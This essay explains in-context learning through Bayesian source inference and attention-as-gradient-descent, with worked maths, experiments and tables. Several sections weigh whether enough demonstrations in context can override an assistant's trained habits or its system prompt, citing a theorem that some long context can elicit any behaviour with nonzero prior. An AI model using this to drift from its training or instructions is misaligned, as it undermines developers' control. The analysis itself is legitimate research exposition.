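# In-context learning as implicit fine-tuning, and whether context overrides what a model learned in training

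## What it means for context to act like training

In-context learning is a change in a language model's behaviour caused by the text it is given, without any change to the numbers that training set inside the model. For example, a model given three English sentences with their French translations, followed by a fourth English sentence alone, will usually translate the fourth into French without being asked. The term dates from the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. Researchers have since explained the effect mainly as either inference about what kind of text the model is processing or a hidden equivalent of further training. Both explanations seem to imply that a long enough text could undo what training instilled, including the habits that developers train into an assistant. Whether it can depends a good deal on what "acts like training" means,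 and people use the phrase in at least three ways.

### Tokens, weights and context

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" might assign "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15, and "of" almost nothing. To write text, the system picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again. The model's output therefore becomes part of its input, so one odd reply can influence all the replies after it.

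The context is all the text a model can read when it produces its next token, including instructions, earlier turns of the conversation and its own earlier output. It can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. The weights are the numbers the model uses to turn this text into probabilities for the next token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed while people use the model.

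Training starts with pretraining, in which a model predicts the next token of an enormous body of text, and each wrong guess leads to a small correction of its weights. The resulting model continues text plausibly but makes a poor assistant. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early example in which a model, asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, responded with a request to explain gravity to a six-year-old. In post-training, developers turn the pretrained model into an assistant by training it on example answers to instructions, then on pairs of answers in which one is preferable, then on problems with checkable solutions. Fine-tuning means any further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples, and it changes the weights.

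Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If they are right, the other characters probably survive post-training with a lower probability. That probability is an example of a prior, meaning how likely the model makes a behaviour before the context gives any evidence about it.

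### Where context enters the computation

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of a dozen to about a hundred blocks. Each block contains an attention layer and a feed-forward layer, also called an MLP (multilayer perceptron).

Attention mixes information between tokens. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate the need for it with the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired". Change the last word to "wide" and "it" refers to the road instead of the chicken. To build a useful vector for a word like "it", the model has to draw on the vectors of other words. It does so with a weighted sum:

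$$a_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the output for the token at position $i$, $v_j$ is a vector computed from the token at position $j$, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share that token $j$ gets in the sum. The model computes these shares, which add up to one, by comparing a "query" from token $i$ with a "key" from each token up to and including $i$. A closer match gives a larger share.

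The feed-forward layer then transforms each position's vector separately, with the same weights at every position. Attention is the only part of the block that takes in information from other tokens, so a worked example early in the context can change the answer at the end only through attention. The feed-forward layers can only process what attention has brought in from other positions. The matrices that produce the queries, keys and values are fixed, but the shares and the vectors in the sum change with the context, and each new example adds terms to the sum.

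### Demonstrations, few and many

A worked example placed in the context is called a demonstration, or shot. A few-shot prompt has a handful of them, and a zero-shot prompt has none. Jurafsky and Martin advise using only a small number, because returns diminish and because demonstrations seem to help mainly by showing the task and the format of the answer. By contrast, *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) studies many-shot prompting, in which a model keeps improving over dozens to hundreds of demonstrations.

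How much a model can learn from a long context depends partly on its weights. According to *MachineLearningLM* (2025), general-purpose language models struggle to learn from many examples on standard machine-learning problems, such as sorting the rows of a table into classes. After extra pretraining on synthetic tasks of this kind, accuracy rose steadily as the number of demonstrations increased from 8 to 1,024.

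Some researchers would not call this learning, because the weights don't change and whatever the model picked up is gone when the conversation ends. Sewon Min, who has studied what demonstrations contribute, argued in an interview for The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context* that acquiring a new ability takes gradient updates, and that context mainly locates abilities the model already has. The disagreement is partly about the word "learning", but if Min is right, context could never teach a model something that training left out, even though fine-tuning could.

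### Two ways to count evidence

Bayes' rule gives the effect of evidence on the probability of a hypothesis. In the log-odds form that Bigelow and colleagues apply to language models, it reads:

$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)}=\log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')}+\log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')}$$

The symbol $c$ stands for the behaviour that the context demonstrates, such as a boastful persona, $c'$ for everything else the model might do, and $x$ for the context. The left side is the posterior log-odds of $c$ against $c'$, given the context. The first term on the right is the prior log-odds. The last term is the log of the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the context would be under $c$ and under $c'$.

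Suppose the persona starts with a probability of one in a thousand, or log-odds of −6.9. Each independent demonstration is three times as probable under the persona as otherwise, so it adds 1.1 to the log-odds. The probability is still under 3% after three demonstrations, but it reaches 42% after six, 69% after seven and 98% after ten. Because each demonstration adds the same amount to the log-odds, the probability follows an S-shaped curve, passing 50% where the log-odds pass zero. Bigelow and colleagues fit the behavior of real models using a version of this calculation in which the evidence grows more slowly than the number of demonstrations.

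Training works on the weights, by gradient descent:

$$W_{\text{new}}=W_{\text{old}}-\eta\,\nabla_W L$$

$W$ stands for the weights, and $L$ for the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted a training example. The gradient $\nabla_W L$ is how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. For example, a model with one weight, 0.5, that multiplies its input predicts 1 for an input of 2. If the right answer was 3 and the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is −4, and a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight to 0.9 and the prediction to 1.8.

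Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, write the update for a simple linear layer as a sum over training examples. Each term is an example's error signal, already scaled by the learning rate, multiplied by its input, which in the case just given is 0.2 times 2. Bayesian evidence from independent demonstrations is also a sum with one term per example, which helps to explain why the two are easy to confuse. But Bayes' rule redistributes probability among hypotheses that already have some, while gradient descent can move the weights to settings that correspond to nothing the model did before.

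### Three claims

In its weakest sense, which I'll call the shift claim, "context acts like training" means that context moves a model's behaviour towards what the context demonstrates. The claim doesn't specify how far behaviour moves, so it would hold if boastful examples in the context raised a model's rate of boastful answers from one in a thousand to one in a hundred.

The override claim is that enough context makes a demonstrated behaviour more likely than the one the model would otherwise show, provided the demonstrated behaviour had some probability to begin with. This seems inevitable from the arithmetic above, because the prior puts the demonstrated behaviour at a finite disadvantage and every demonstration reduces it. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of the claim for models that behave like a mixture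 of distinguishable components. The theorem shows that some sufficiently long context will have this effect, but not that every long context will.

The inevitability also depends on later demonstrations continuing to add enough to the log-odds. Suppose the first demonstration adds 1.1 and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The total added never exceeds 2.2, so a behaviour that started at −6.9 stays improbable however many demonstrations follow, even though each one shifts the model. The proviso about prior probability excludes very little on its own, because the last step of a transformer gives every token a probability above zero. In practice, the outcome depends on how small the prior is and how much text fits in the context.

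The strongest claim is equivalence, meaning that context has the same effect as fine-tuning on the same text. Dai and colleagues state it most directly, proposing to understand in-context learning as "implicit finetuning". *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) offers the related hypothesis that the model performs gradient-based optimisation as it processes its context. The equivalence claim concerns what the model does while the demonstrations are in its context, and does not imply that the effect lasts after they are removed.

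If in-context learning is equivalent to fine-tuning, and enough fine-tuning can replace any behaviour, then context can override what a model learned in training. But override, however dramatic, is only weak evidence of equivalence, because it could happen in other ways. For example, a model that merely selects among characters it learned in pretraining could completely abandon its usual manner after a few hundred demonstrations, yet change quite differently when fine-tuned on the same demonstrations.

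### Context against training, and context against context

Most deployed assistants begin every conversation with a system prompt, opening instructions that set the assistant's task or role and that the user normally does not see. Jurafsky and Martin note that the system prompt for Claude, Anthropic's assistant, runs to thousands of tokens. A system prompt is context and changes no weights. When an assistant gradually stops following its system prompt, later context has overridden earlier context, and the effects of training may not have weakened.

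The log-odds form keeps the two contests apart if the evidence has separate terms for the system prompt $s$ and for the later text $x$:

$$\log\frac{p(c\mid s,x)}{p(c'\mid s,x)}=\log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')}+\log\frac{p(s\mid c)}{p(s\mid c')}+\log\frac{p(x\mid s,c)}{p(x\mid s,c')}$$

Suppose $c$ is answering in French, and a model addressed in English starts with log-odds of −5 for it. A system prompt requiring French adds 9, which brings the log-odds to +4, a probability of 98%. If each further exchange in English then subtracts 0.5, the probability falls to 50% after eight exchanges. The model is drifting away from its instructions, but towards what training would have produced without the system prompt, which is the opposite of overriding training.

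Overriding training and overriding a system prompt also scale differently in theory. In Wolf and colleagues' bounds, the length of text needed to guarantee a behaviour grows only with the logarithm of how improbable training made it, whereas an opposing system prompt increases the required length in proportion to its own. Real cases involve both, because training also determines how closely a model follows system prompts. The obvious control is to run the same later text without the system prompt.

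### What would count against each claim

Demonstrations that left a model's behaviour unchanged, or pushed it the other way, would be evidence against the shift claim, but it is hard to decide in advance what the demonstrations show. A post by the Stanford AI Lab describes experiments on 12 models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, in which the researchers replaced the correct answer in each demonstration with a random one from the permitted set. Performance barely fell, and it stayed well above performance with no demonstrations. If the demonstrations showed a random pairing of questions and answers, the models failed to move towards it. If they showed a kind of task, with its typical questions and possible answers, the models moved towards it as expected. The second description seems better, but an experimenter who picks the description after seeing the result can make any result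 fit the claim.

The override claim is harder to refute, because a model that keeps its trained behaviour after 100 demonstrations might change it after 1,000. Evidence against the claim would be a behaviour with a measurable prior that becomes more likely with the first demonstrations, then levels off while still less likely than its rival, with plenty of room left in the context. Reversed labels offer a clean test. The experimenter marks positive reviews as negative and vice versa, then scores the model's answers on new reviews against the true labels. Accuracy below 50% means that the context has overridden training. Accuracy that levels off above 50% as demonstrations accumulate would count against the claim.

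The test of the equivalence claim is to give one model the same examples both ways, in context and through fine-tuning, and compare its answers to new questions. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (Chlon and Huang, 2026) measures each route by the bits it saves, defined as the base-two logarithm of how many times more probable the correct answer becomes. A rise in probability from one in eight to one in two saves two bits. The paper shows that the two routes can differ, and that the better one is whichever brings the model's predictions closer to the best that the data allow. With GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, the paper's statistical test correctly picked the better route in 61,948 of 64,000 sequences of questions. Equal scores would not establish equivalence, because two routes can save the same number of bits on average and get different questions right.

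The random-answer experiments don't by themselves refute the claim that in-context learning is equivalent to fine-tuning. The Stanford post contrasts them with ordinary supervised learning, which random answers would cripple, but the equivalence claim is about fine-tuning a model that already knows a great deal. Such a model might also learn the format and range of answers from randomly labelled examples and keep its old knowledge for the rest. Chlon and Huang's analysis allows for this, since either context or fine-tuning can correct the model's general expectations about the answers. A fair test has to fine-tune the same model on the same examples, using a range of learning rates and numbers of passes through the data, because all of these count as fine-tuning and one badly chosen setting would prove little. If no setting reproduces the pattern of answers that the context produces, the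 equivalence claim is false for that model and that task.

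## A model that infers what kind of document it is reading

Bayes' rule can describe a language model only if the model has a set of hypotheses to weigh, and next-token prediction doesn't obviously supply one. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes that the hypotheses are kinds of document. A Wikipedia biography, for example, tends to give a person's name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model that identifies a text as a biography from its opening will predict the rest better, so pretraining favours models that make this inference. On this account, a prompt full of demonstrations triggers the same inference. After "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives its highest probability to "Polish".

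### Documents from a mixture of sources

Xie and colleagues describe pretraining text with hidden Markov models. A Markov chain moves from state to state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. In a hidden Markov model, each state produces a token, and a reader sees the tokens but not the states. In a biography, the states might be "name", "nationality" and "occupation", and the nationality state might produce the token "German". A table of transition probabilities gives the chance of moving from one state to another, and different kinds of document have different tables.

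Each such table defines a source, which Xie and colleagues call a concept. In their model, a document comes about in two steps: chance picks a source $\theta$ according to a prior $p(\theta)$, and that source then generates the whole document. The best possible predictor doesn't know which source it is dealing with, so it averages the predictions of all of them:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{\theta}p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid x)$$

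Here $x$ is the text so far, $y$ is the next token, and $p(\theta\mid x)$ is the posterior probability of source $\theta$. As the text grows, the posterior usually concentrates on one source, so the average approaches that source's prediction. If a model learns to approximate this average well in pretraining, it can also learn in context.

However, none of the sources would normally produce a list of demonstrations. A real biography continues from "German" to something like "physicist", whereas the prompt jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Such jumps are improbable under the right source and could be less improbable under a wrong one. Classical theorems about Bayesian inference from large samples typically assume that the observations are independent or that they come from one of the hypotheses, so they don't settle whether the model will infer the right source.

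### What the theorem requires and what it proves

Xie and colleagues assume that the model matches the pretraining distribution exactly, that the demonstrated source $\theta^*$ belongs to the mixture, and that the prior covers every source in the mixture. Every demonstration is $k$ tokens long, and a delimiter such as a line break separates one from the next. The delimiter must not be strong evidence for a wrong source, and the way demonstrations begin must resemble what normally follows a delimiter. This resemblance can be looser when the right answer is clearly more probable than the runner-up.

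The main condition is that the sources can be told apart despite the odd form of the prompt. For every rival source $\theta$, it requires

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\,\|\,\theta)>\epsilon_{\text{start}}+\epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}_j$ measures roughly how much the $j$-th token of a demonstration adds, on average, to the log-odds of the demonstrated source against the rival. The left side is therefore the evidence in one demonstration. The right side allows for misleading evidence from the unnatural start of each demonstration and from the delimiter. Longer demonstrations increase the left side but not the right.

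If the condition holds for every rival, then as the number of demonstrations $n$ grows without limit, the model's most probable answer to a new question becomes the most probable answer under the demonstrated task. The model's error rate becomes as low as any predictor could achieve. In the proof, each rival's weight relative to $\theta^*$ contains the factor $\exp(n\,r_n)$, where $r_n$ is the average log-likelihood ratio per demonstration. Under the condition, $r_n$ approaches a negative number, so this factor shrinks exponentially towards zero. The prior contributes a factor that stays fixed as $n$ grows, so enough demonstrations outweigh it.

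This is the clearest version of the argument for the override claim, but the theorem only covers the limit as the number of demonstrations goes to infinity, and doesn't specify how many a real prompt would need. It also covers only pretraining. If post-training only changes the prior over existing sources, as the persona selection model of Marks, Lindsey and Olah suggests, the argument also applies to an assistant's trained habits. It may not apply if post-training alters or removes sources.

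Some rivals may be too similar to $\theta^*$ to satisfy the condition, and the model may then never settle on the right source. But a similar source gives similar answers, and Xie and colleagues prove that the extra error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the demonstrations. They tested the effect of length with GPT-3 on LAMBADA, a test of completing passages. GPT-3 scored 69.8% with five short demonstrations and 70.7% with five about twice as long, even though the test passages were short. It scored 69.6% when the five short ones were included twice and 71.4% with ten different short ones. The differences are in the expected direction but too small to be strong evidence.

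### Ten demonstrations, and a source that can never win

Suppose there are only two possible sources, and the one that produced the demonstrations starts at odds of 1 to 999. Suppose also that each demonstration is twice as likely under that source as under the other, so each one doubles the odds. After five demonstrations the odds are 32 to 999, a probability of 3%. After ten they are 1,024 to 999, slightly better than even, and after fifteen the probability is 97%. A source that started at one in a million would reach even odds after about twenty demonstrations.

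The same example shows why the distinguishability condition matters. If the join between demonstrations is 1.6 times as likely under the rival as under the demonstrated source, each demonstration multiplies the odds in favor of the demonstrated source by 1.25 instead of 2, and reaching even odds takes 31 demonstrations instead of 10. If the join is 2.5 times as likely under the rival, the factor is 0.8, and each demonstration makes the demonstrated source less probable.

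If the demonstrated source has a prior of zero, its odds stay at zero however many times they are doubled. By contrast, Wolf and colleagues prove within their framework that some long enough context can bring out any behaviour with a non-zero probability. A source can have a prior of zero even when every token it produces has a positive probability, because other sources can produce the same tokens. The posterior then moves towards the available sources that fit the text best, and the predictions stay wrong to the extent that the best fit is poor.

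Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, measured this remaining error in small transformers. In their training data, each token stood for a pair of values, and the two values followed independent Markov chains. At test time they scrambled the labels, so the values that the tokens had stood for in training no longer followed independent chains. An exact Bayesian predictor based only on the training family should lose 2.237 more bits per token than a predictor given the true source, however long the text. After 1,024 tokens, the transformer's excess loss was 2.309 bits per token, and the exact Bayesian predictor's was 2.299 on the same sequences.

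Feder and Urbanke also changed the source after 256 tokens, although sources never changed within a sequence in training. An exact Bayesian predictor based on that training data still treats the outdated tokens as evidence. When both chains changed, its expected extra loss at token 1,024 was 0.345 bits, and the transformer's was 0.350. At least in this setting, early context still affected predictions long after it stopped being relevant.

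### The GINC experiments

Xie and colleagues tested their account on GINC (Generative IN-Context learning dataset), an artificial language. Each hidden state combines an entity with a property, such as Einstein with nationality, and a fixed lookup table maps the pair to a token. The entity usually stays the same from one step to the next while the property changes. Five sources share the lookup table but differ in how properties follow one another. The training set has 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens.

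They trained transformers of three sizes on this language, and also LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), an older design that processes one token at a time and carries a running memory instead of using attention. The prompts contained up to 64 demonstrations of three to ten tokens each, and the model had to predict the last token of a new example. Accuracy generally rose with both the number and the length of the demonstrations. With 64 demonstrations of ten tokens, the averages over five training runs were:

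| Model | 50-token vocabulary | 100-token vocabulary | 150-token vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 60.2% | 67.4% | 92.8% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 81.2% | 84.6% | 98.4% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 84.7% | 88.7% | 98.1% |
| LSTM | 95.8% | 95.8% | 99.2% |

Random guessing among 50 tokens would be right 2% of the time. A larger vocabulary makes the task easier because each token reveals more about the hidden state behind it.

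In-context learning depended on training with a mixture of sources. When Xie and colleagues trained a transformer on a single source, extra demonstrations didn't help. In-context learning also failed after training on random transitions, even though that data contained every possible pair of neighbouring tokens. The LSTMs' high scores count against any explanation that makes attention essential. They suggest that the structure of the training data matters more than the design of the network, at least for a language this simple.

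Some of the results don't follow from the theorem. Reordering the same four demonstrations changed accuracy by 10 to 40%, although the order of independent evidence shouldn't matter. In a version of GINC with more predictable transitions, accuracy was lower with a few demonstrations than with none, and recovered only as more were added. Xie and colleagues suspect that the prompt's unfamiliar format was a distraction at first. GPT-3 behaves similarly, so GINC resembles real models partly in ways the theory doesn't explain. Other researchers have since fitted scaling laws to models trained on GINC and tested whether real language models follow Bayes' rule.

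In-context learning failed when the demonstrations came from five sources absent from the training data, as expected if those sources had a prior probability of zero.

### Tasks that were not in the training data

Large language models sometimes succeed where the GINC transformer failed. The Stanford AI Lab post describes an experiment in which GPT-3 learned almost perfectly to label sports as animals and vegetables as sports, a task unlikely to appear in ordinary text. The post suggests that a source may have separable parts, so that a model can combine familiar categories with a familiar operation such as swapping labels. That would reconcile the result with the Bayesian account, which also has to explain why random labels do little harm. But allowing such combinations makes the account harder to test, because almost any task might be a new combination of old parts.

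*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) avoided the problem by using tasks that could be counted. Each task was a list of eight hidden numbers. A question was another list of eight numbers, and its answer was found by multiplying the two lists number by number, adding up the products, and adding some noise. Each transformer saw up to 16 questions in a sequence, with the answers to the earlier ones. The researchers trained models on anywhere from a few tasks to about a million, then tested them on new tasks.

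They compared the transformer with two ideal predictors. The first, which I'll call the recall predictor, has the list of training tasks and averages over them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples. The second is ridge regression, which finds the hidden numbers that best fit the examples, with a penalty on large values. It is also exactly Bayesian, but its prior covers every possible list of hidden numbers.

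With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the recall predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more data per task generally made the model more like the recall predictor. Above that threshold, more data made it more like ridge regression, even though recall would have given a lower training loss. The transformer also beat a version of the recall predictor that replaced each task with a cloud of similar ones, so blurred memories of the training tasks couldn't account for this behaviour.

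Raventós and colleagues called the result non-Bayesian because a Bayesian predictor whose prior contains only the training tasks can't learn a new one. But ridge regression is also Bayesian, with a wider prior. A Bayesian predictor still can't learn a task to which its prior gives zero probability, but the list of training tasks doesn't determine which tasks those are. A model trained on enough examples of a family may give some probability to the whole family, while remaining unable to learn a source outside it, such as Feder and Urbanke's scrambled one.

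### When recall gives way to a general solution, and the reverse

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explained the choice between the two solutions by applying Bayes' rule to training itself. They studied regression, a classification task, and a task of predicting balls drawn from urns. In each, they treated the transformer as a weighted average of a recall predictor and a general one. The log-odds of recall against the general solution are

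$$\eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D)-\Delta K(D)^{\beta}$$

$N$ is the number of training steps and $D$ the number of tasks. $\Delta L$ is how much lower the training loss is for recall. The last term penalises recall for its greater complexity, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are constants fitted to the transformer's behaviour.

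Recall has to store every task, so its penalty grows with the number of tasks. At a fixed amount of training, adding tasks moves a model from recall to the general solution. More training moves it back toward recall, because the evidence for recall accumulates while the penalty stays fixed. With a moderate number of tasks, a model can learn the general solution early and later lose it. The time until this happens grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks. The formula closely predicted the transformers' outputs with only three fitted constants per set of 11 training runs. The average $R^2$ was 0.97 for regression (1 would be a perfect fit), the average rank correlation was 0.97 for the urns, and the average agreement was 0.92 for classification.

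Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the claim that models above the threshold only become more general. In regression with 256 or 512 tasks, their models approached both predictors during training but approached recall faster. Their runs lasted 100,000 steps, whereas Raventós and colleagues trained small models for up to two million steps, with more tasks, and saw no turn away from ridge regression. These observations are compatible, and the two groups disagree about what would happen after much longer training.

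Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derived the timing from the data alone, with no fitted constants. Their documents are random draws of words from one of $D$ topics, and each topic is a set of frequencies for $K$ words. The general solution estimates the probability of a word from its count in the document so far:

$$\frac{\text{count}+1}{t+K}$$

where $t$ is the number of words read. A transformer can learn this rule from an amount of training data that doesn't depend on the number of topics. Recall emerges only once the training tokens outnumber the frequencies that describe the topics, which is about 16,000 for 512 topics and 32 words. With many topics, the general solution therefore comes first and lasts longer.

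The two solutions also need different amounts of context. Recognising one of $D$ known topics takes a number of words proportional to $\log D$, after which the error falls exponentially. Learning a new topic takes at least about $K$ words to get started, and the error then falls only as $(K-1)/2t$. If language models are similar, a context should bring out a familiar behaviour with far fewer words than it needs to teach an unfamiliar one, and the claim that context overrides training is most plausible for behaviours the model already learned in pretraining.

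Whether a general solution lasts indefinitely seems to depend on the network's capacity. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sets of Markov chains and found two thresholds. With fewer than about 94 chains, the models went on to recall the chains without learning the best general solution. Between 94 and about 7,000, they learned it and then lost it. Above 7,000, Gibson and colleagues expect it to last, because the network can't reliably store so many chains. They estimated the upper threshold by extrapolating from how long the general solution lasted with smaller sets, so it is less certain than the lower one.

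Their recall networks also provide direct evidence of the inference that Xie and colleagues proposed. Inside the network, one vector encodes which chain the sequence seems to come from. When the researchers replaced this vector with one from a sequence generated by another chain, the network's predictions matched the other chain, even though the context was unchanged.

Recall and the general solution can also coexist in one model. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers on three common tasks and many rare ones. The models recalled the common tasks using one set of directions in their internal vectors and learned new tasks using a nearly perpendicular set. Suppressing the second set removed 85% to nearly 100% of the benefit of context on new tasks, but at most 4% on the common ones. Adding rare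 tasks shifted the models toward the general solution because it left less training data for each rare task. When Yan and colleagues kept the data per rare task constant, the shift disappeared over the range they could test, which fits Cagnetta and Christensen's calculation.

It isn't clear where large language models fall on these scales because, as Raventós and colleagues point out, nobody has a good way to divide text into tasks and count them. But Yan and colleagues found a similar separation between familiar and unnatural word tasks in 12 pretrained models, with one partial exception. They also gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small assistant model from Meta, up to 128 statements by one of three personas. They described the model's internal state as a mixture of the three, and the correct persona's share rose from one third to 0.95 with more statements. A posterior would rise in the same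 way, but a real model has no known correct posterior to compare the mixture with, and Yan and colleagues have not tested whether changing the mixture changes what the model writes.

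## Attention as a step of gradient descent

The Bayesian account describes which predictions a model should make, but not how a transformer's layers compute them. For example, a computer can solve ridge regression with an exact formula or approach the same answer by gradient descent. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, by Johannes von Oswald and colleagues, shows that a simplified attention layer can take one gradient step, using the demonstrations as training examples. The step changes the weights of a much smaller model that exists only implicitly in the vectors passing through the layer.

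### One layer, one step

The small model is linear: it predicts $y=Wx$. Each demonstration is an input $x_i$ with its answer $y_i$, and a single token vector holds both. The loss is half the average squared error over $N$ demonstrations:

$$L(W)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|Wx_i-y_i\|^2$$

Starting from weights $W_0$, one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes them by

$$\Delta W=-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_0x_i-y_i)\,x_i^{\top}$$

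Each demonstration contributes its prediction error multiplied by its input. The prediction for a new input $x_{\text{test}}$ moves from $W_0x_{\text{test}}$ to $(W_0+\Delta W)x_{\text{test}}$.

An attention layer can't change any weights, but it can change token vectors, and for a linear model that is enough:

$$(W_0+\Delta W)x_i-y_i=W_0x_i-(y_i-\Delta W x_i)$$

The left side is the error after the weights change, and the right side is the error with the old weights after $\Delta Wx_i$ is subtracted from the answer. The two are equal, so a layer that subtracts $\Delta Wx_j$ from the answer in every token $j$ has in effect taken the gradient step.

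Ordinary attention computes its shares with a function called softmax. Von Oswald and colleagues leave it out, which gives linear attention:

$$e_j\leftarrow e_j+P\sum_{i=1}^{N}v_i\,(k_i^{\top}q_j)$$

Here $e_j=(x_j,y_j)$ is the token vector, $q$, $k$ and $v$ are queries, keys and values, and the matrix $P$ scales the result. Von Oswald and colleagues choose query and key matrices that keep the input and erase the answer, so that $k_i^{\top}q_j=x_i^{\top}x_j$. Their value matrix computes $v_i=(0,\;W_0x_i-y_i)$, which is the starting model's error on demonstration $i$, and $P$ multiplies everything by $\eta/N$. The layer then adds the following to the answer part of token $j$:

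$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_0x_i-y_i)\,x_i^{\top}x_j=-\Delta W x_j$$

This is exactly the required change. The question enters as the token $(x_{\text{test}},\,-W_0x_{\text{test}})$, whose second part is the starting prediction with its sign reversed. The layer changes that part to $-(W_0+\Delta W)x_{\text{test}}$, and reversing the sign again gives the prediction after one gradient step. Each additional layer can perform another step.

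### Whether more demonstrations make a larger step

Suppose pretraining has left the small model with a weight of +1, so that it outputs its input unchanged. The context contains demonstrations of $y=-x$, with inputs of 1 or −1. For an input of 1, the error is 1 − (−1) = 2, and multiplying by the input gives 2. For an input of −1, the error is −2, and multiplying by the input also gives 2. Every demonstration therefore lowers the weight by the same amount.

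If the layer adds up the gradients with a step size of 0.05, each demonstration lowers the weight by 0.1. Ten demonstrations bring it to 0, and twenty bring it to −1, which fits them perfectly. If the layer averages the gradients, the average is 2 however many there are, and the weight always ends at 0.9. The last column of this table adds a Bayesian estimate for comparison, with a prior that counts as much as ten demonstrations of $y=x$:

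| Demonstrations | Gradients summed | Gradients averaged | Bayesian estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 20 | −1 | 0.9 | −0.33 |
| 40 | −3 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| 100 | −9 | 0.9 | −0.82 |

If attention performs a gradient step, whether longer contexts override more of what the model learned in training depends on whether the step sums or averages over the demonstrations. With summing, they do, but the weight eventually overshoots, and after forty demonstrations it is as far from −1 as it was at the start. With averaging, a single demonstration turns the weight negative if the step size is above 0.5, and no number of them does if it is below 0.5. If the demonstrations were noisy, adding more would still help by making the averaged step more accurate, but it wouldn't make the step larger. More layers would also help, since each could take its own step. At a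 step size of 0.05, the weight would turn negative at the fourteenth layer, but the number of layers is fixed for a given model and doesn't grow with the context.

The construction of von Oswald and colleagues averages the gradient over the $N$ demonstrations, because $P$ contains $1/N$. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that $P$ is supposed to be a fixed weight matrix, yet it would have to change with the number of demonstrations and would be infinite with none. The objection seems right for linear attention. In most of von Oswald and colleagues' experiments $N$ was 10, so training could settle on a constant equal to $\eta/10$. With twenty demonstrations, a layer with that constant would take a step twice as large as averaging would give, because it would sum the gradients without adjusting for their number.

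Softmax makes averaging more natural because the shares add up to one at any context length. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) analyses a single softmax head, whereas a layer usually runs several in parallel. With suitable weights, the head's output converges as the context grows and points in the direction of one gradient step on the whole population of examples. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) also finds that softmax attention behaves like linear attention when prompts are very long. By contrast, *Learning without training* (2025), which derives exact weight patches, obtains one gradient step on a summed loss in a simplified linear setting.

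The number of demonstrations can still matter under softmax, because they share attention with the rest of the context. Suppose ten other tokens contribute nothing to the step and every token gets equal attention. Ten demonstrations then receive half of the attention and twenty receive two thirds, so the step grows, but it can never exceed the averaged step. In the example, the weight would fall toward 0.9 but never below it.

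### What small transformers learn

Hand-picked weights prove only that a layer could work this way. To see what training produces, von Oswald and colleagues trained single linear attention layers on regression tasks. Each task had its own hidden weights, drawn from a normal distribution, and typically ten demonstrations. Each demonstration paired ten input numbers between −1 and 1 with a noiseless answer. For comparison, they took one gradient step from weights of zero, using the learning rate that worked best across 10,000 tasks.

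The trained layer and the gradient step had the same loss on new tasks, and their predictions responded almost identically to changes in the input. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights matched the construction, and a layer with weights halfway between the two performed equally well. The trained layer and the gradient step also got worse in the same way when the inputs were larger than in training. This is good evidence that the layer had learned to take a gradient step. But a single linear attention layer can't compute much else, so the match is less surprising than it would be in a large network.

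The match was looser in networks closer to a real transformer. Trained networks with several layers did better than ordinary gradient descent with one step per layer. Their behaviour fitted a variant of gradient descent that von Oswald and colleagues call GD++, which also transforms the inputs at every step. For five layers, GD++ needed ten tuned constants, and a simple rescaling no longer made the trained weights interchangeable with the constructed ones. Networks with softmax also resembled the construction, but less closely.

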